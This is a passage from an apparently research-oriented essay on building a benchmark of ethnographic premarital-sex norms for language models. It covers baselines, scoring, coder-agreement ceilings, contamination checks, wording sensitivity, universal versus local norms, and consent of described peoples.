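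Model A seems to give every society in a region the answer typical of that region. Model B makes more mistakes about typical societies but gets most of the exceptions right, which it could hardly do without some information about those particular peoples. The real figure for copying a neighbour may be lower than 70 percent, because Eff found that sexual norms clustered less than most other customs. Anyone with the Atlas's table and a map could calculate it.

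Another baseline removes the society's name and gives the model only the location and date. If the model does as well with "a people living in this valley in 1860" as with "the Bohogue", the name has not improved its performance.

A language model might also infer the norm from a society's other customs. *Paternity Uncertainty and Parent–Offspring Conflict Explain Restrictions on Female Premarital Sex* tested such links in 128 nonindustrial societies, using predictors that included marriage payments, where couples lived, fathers' care for children, and parents' control over whom a daughter married. Researchers could fit a statistical model to these traits and see how well it predicts the norm in societies left out of the fitting. This baseline is stricter than the others and perhaps too strict, because a language model that correctly infers the norm from a people's marriage payments is still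 using accurate information about that people.

Tests that use numerical scales need a baseline too, such as predicting the world average for every society. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models' estimates for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A country with average values would seem well represented even if the model had no information about it. The study therefore also considers how far each estimate departs from the global average.

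### Separate scores for coverage and default profile

The coverage score would be the model's balanced accuracy on the society-named prompts. It would be reported next to the baselines, with a margin of error that allows for Galton's problem.

For the default profile, researchers would remove the society and the date and ask whether people should permit sex before marriage. No answer is correct, so the result is a description, for example that a model answered "permit" in 95 of 100 runs. On this item that matches 257 societies and differs from 260. With a few dozen items, researchers could calculate for each society

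resemblance = items where the default matches the society's entry ÷ items with an entry for that society

and report which regions and ways of life score highest. They would have to exclude societies with only a few entries, which could reach 0 or 100 percent by chance.

Researchers shouldn't average the two results, but comparing them can be useful. Suppose a model's default is "permit", and it wrongly gives that answer for 40 percent of strict societies but wrongly answers "prohibit" for only 10 percent of permissive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 75 percent, but its error rate is four times as high where its default is wrong. It may be using the default to fill gaps in its knowledge.

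### How high a perfect model could score

Even a model that knew every relevant fact would not match the table completely, because coders make mistakes. Take a question with two answers and suppose that each coder independently gets the right one with probability p. Two coders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

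If two coders agree on 80 percent of societies, each is right about 89 percent of the time, so a perfect model would match one coder's table for about 89 percent of societies. This limit rises to about 95 percent when the coders agree on 90 percent of societies and falls to about 82 percent when they agree on 70 percent. With a limit of 82 percent, a model that scores 72 percent is 10 points below a perfect model's score, rather than 28.

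The calculation assumes that the coders' mistakes are independent. If both follow the same misleading passage, they agree more often than their accuracy warrants.

Gray's codebook gives no rate of agreement for the premarital column, so a test-maker would need to have some of the societies coded again to measure it. An easier first estimate could come from *Sexual Attitudes and Practices* (Broude and Greene, 1986), a file of twenty variables coded separately for the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Comparing the closest of these variables with the Atlas would show roughly how often two teams reach the same answer, although the categories may differ.

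### Has the model already read the answers?

A score well above the limit would suggest that the model had learned the coders' mistakes from the table. It could have done so because such data are freely available online. Murdock and colleagues' digital Atlas is a free 7-megabyte download, last updated in December 2025. Individual entries also appear on public web pages. For example, a D-PLACE page lists Broude and Greene's codes for sex outside marriage in each of 109 societies, 48 of which allowed it only for husbands.

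A model may instead have learned the norm from the ethnography behind the entry. This still counts as coverage, which is supposed to include what a model has learned from books. But agreement then shows only that the model learned the ethnographer's account, which may not match what the people thought.

A quick way to check whether a model has memorised the codes is to ask it for a code by the Atlas's column number and the society's identifier. If the model does better this way than when asked an ordinary question, it has probably seen the table. Ruling out other kinds of exposure takes more work.

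| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that nobody has published | The model copied the table | It read the ethnography |
| New codes from texts that were never online | It read the table or the ethnography | It inferred the norm from the region or from other customs |
| Descendants' own reports | The answer key repeats the ethnographer's mistakes | The norm has changed since |

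Unpublished codes are the most practical option. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* tested models on previously unpublished codes for six features of moving or making sounds in unison. The models did no worse on these than on the main dataset, so there was no sign that they relied on memorised codes, though the six features may also have been easier to code. For the Atlas, coders could look for the premarital norms of some of the 693 societies with no entry. They would have to keep most of the new codes private, because a model might learn them from the web within a year or two. Outsiders couldn't then check the entries, but a trusted archive could hold them and let other researchers run tests there.

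Unpublished field notes would be the strongest check. If an ethnographer's notebooks from the 1930s have never been digitized, no model has been trained on them, and a coder can extract norms that don't appear in the published book. But there are probably few such notebooks for any one question, and the ethnographer's other publications may reveal much of their content.

Of the three, only descendants' reports don't depend on the ethnographer. They work badly for this item, because nearly all the women in Bahrami-Rad and colleagues' data thought virginity important, and a model could match them by always answering "yes". Matching people to ancestors by language can also pick the wrong society, as with the Central African Pygmy groups that adopted the languages of their Bantu trading partners, according to D-PLACE. Descendants are the right people to ask about present norms, but their answers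 can seldom establish what their ancestors thought.

### Culture as a list of facts

Many anthropologists would object to the test whatever its results. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 benchmarks and identified six recurring faults. Many benchmark builders take their material from sites such as Reddit, whose users are mostly Western, urban men. Some treat countries as cultures, reduce moral judgment to rating scales, or ask questions without their context. Some take the majority's answer as correct and treat disagreement as noise. Most let a few annotators stand for a whole group, a fault marked for 16 benchmarks in the paper's table (which lists 21 benchmarks, not 20).

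More than a century ago, Franz Boas raised a more fundamental objection than sampling when he argued against describing cultures as lists of traits. Later anthropologists argued that people who write about a culture help to create it, rather than just recording what is already there. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to treat culture as something people do, dispute and change. The Atlas is very far from this because it describes each society as a list of coded traits.

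A test built from the Atlas would avoid two of the six faults, since its societies aren't countries and its entries don't come from Reddit. It would still have the other four, and some would be worse, because the data on an entire people may come from one visitor and one coder, and the coding reduces a rule and all its exceptions to a single digit.

Test-makers could fix some of this. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disputes and allowing several "ground truths". That would help with the Kikuyu custom of *ngweko*, which could fit either of two categories, one permitting and the other prohibiting. A fair test would mark the entry as disputed, accept either answer, and report separate scores for disputed and undisputed societies. It could also attach the ethnographer's passage to each question so that readers can judge the code themselves.

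No repair of this kind would show how a model handles competing norms in a real situation, such as the student's letter to her grandparents. Testing that requires open-ended tasks and people from the community to judge the results. But anyone can check fixed answers and show that the model or the entry is wrong, an advantage that AlKhamissi and colleagues don't discuss. Their criticism is a strong reason not to call a high score "cultural understanding", but it is not much of an argument against looking for peoples about whom a model knows nothing.

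### When the wording changes the result

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raise the more technical objection that the results of cultural tests often reflect how the tests are designed. They gave five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In some versions they reversed the order of the options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries, a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

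They also revisited a finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o ranked the countries when it had to favour one of two, but when it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time, so all 11 countries came out equal.

This is a serious problem for the default profile, which has no right answer to check it against. GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that if researchers added "it depends on the people involved" as an option to the premarital question, some models would always choose it. The version without that option shows which position a model gives when it has to choose one, and the version with it shows whether the model chooses one at all. Researchers should report both, and average the results over several wordings and orders.

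Coverage should be less fragile, because a model that has learned a fact should give the right answer however the question is worded. Researchers could count a society as covered only if the model answers correctly in, say, nine of ten versions of the question. An answer that flips when the options change places was probably a guess. Khan and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the prediction that coverage will be less fragile. When they asked models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. A prompt that software had tuned on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.9. By contrast, Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models understated the differences between societies under several wordings, so some errors are stable.

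Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and invite others to try to overturn the results. Both would take little effort here. For example, the choice of which categories to merge could change a model's score, and a team that made that choice after seeing the answers could pick the version that suited its argument.

### Norms to know and norms to follow

A high coverage score could be misused. In 47 of the Atlas's societies, girls married at or before puberty. A model should be able to report this, but that doesn't mean it should help a user arrange such a marriage.

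In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to separate norms that bind everyone from those that bind only members of a community. They collected 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 community-specific ones from 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against sticking chopsticks upright in rice. At least two of three annotators had to confirm each label, and two other people who relabelled 100 norms agreed well (kappa = 0.78).

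They then tested 21 models for two opposite mistakes, treating a country-specific norm as universal and treating a universal norm as country-specific. The more common mistake depended on the question format. When the models had to label each norm as universal or specific, they mislabelled fewer than 8 percent of the specific norms, but GPT-4.1 labelled 70 percent of the universal ones specific. When the models were asked about one country at a time and had to decide whether a norm belonged to it, they rarely tied universal norms to a country, but for up to a third of the specific norms they answered yes for a country other than the one in the dataset.

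In the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote statements that got a norm's scope wrong, the models assessed them, and GPT-5.5 judged the replies. It classed between 29 percent (o3-mini) and 51 percent (DeepSeek-V3) of each model's replies as harmful, excluding one model that kept refusing. Replies were usually classed as harmful because the model had accepted the statement. How well a model labelled norms was nearly unrelated to how well it did on this task (correlation 0.09).

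Some of these errors may be correct answers, because neighbouring countries share many customs. Upright chopsticks, for example, are bad manners in both Japan and China. A model whose answer reflected this could lose a point, because the dataset ties each specific norm to one source country. The same applies to the 2,348 statements that attributed a norm to a similar country nearby, which make up 41 percent of the statements in the last task. Liang and colleagues interpret confusion between similar countries as imprecise knowledge, but part of it could be accurate knowledge of a shared custom. The label "harmful" is also strong for a response that agrees with a mistake about table manners.

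The universal list has a different weakness, in that some of its norms may be the views of a fairly narrow group. About two-thirds of the list (647 norms) comes from AI safety and ethics benchmarks, compared with 176 norms from human rights instruments. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise one of those benchmarks, Social Chemistry 101, for inheriting the biases of Reddit's users. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about where the boundary lies.

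Even so, the distinction is useful for an ethnographic test. "The Bohogue prohibited it" is a claim about the Bohogue, and a model can get it right without telling anyone else to live that way. Local norms that conflict with a universal one are harder, such as a rule that only girls must remain virgins, which treats girls and boys unequally. ScopeBench probably contains few such conflicts, because it gives each norm only one label and excludes specific norms that overlapped substantially with universal ones. An ethnographic test could mark these conflicts for separate treatment and score whether the model describes the rule correctly. People who are prepared to defend a moral position would then decide what the model should advise.

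### Who may speak for the societies

The people described in the Atlas did not write their entries, and few can have known that the entries would exist. The licence on D-PLACE's pages covers the use of the data, but it is not a substitute for the consent of the people described. Some of their descendants may dislike seeing their great-grandmothers' sexual conduct used to test a language model.

In ScopeBench, researchers living in the countries concerned contributed norms from their own experience, and annotators with native-level familiarity checked them, with pay above the local minimum wage. Involving insiders this way is better than having outsiders guess, but it is not clear that a university researcher in Nairobi has the right to speak for Kikuyu farmers, let alone for the pastoral peoples of northern Kenya. AlKhamissi and colleagues warn against treating any annotator as a representative,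 because a person's answer also reflects their class, sex, generation and religion. A committee of elders would be no better, since older men may describe the rules for girls quite differently from how the girls would.

Descendants can also have reasons to misremember. A family that has been Christian for three generations may sincerely deny that its ancestors ever permitted premarital sex, and a political movement may prefer to portray the past as stricter or freer than it was. Neither their account nor the ethnographer's should automatically override the other.

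A better arrangement would keep both. D-PLACE already stores coders' comments with entries, and a test's builders could add comments from several descendants, women and men of different ages, without requiring them to agree. Where their accounts differ from the ethnographer's, the builders would move the question to the disputed group. Communities could also ask the builders to leave out an item. The test would lose a few societies, and the builders would have to report how many, because the peoples who object may differ from those who don't.
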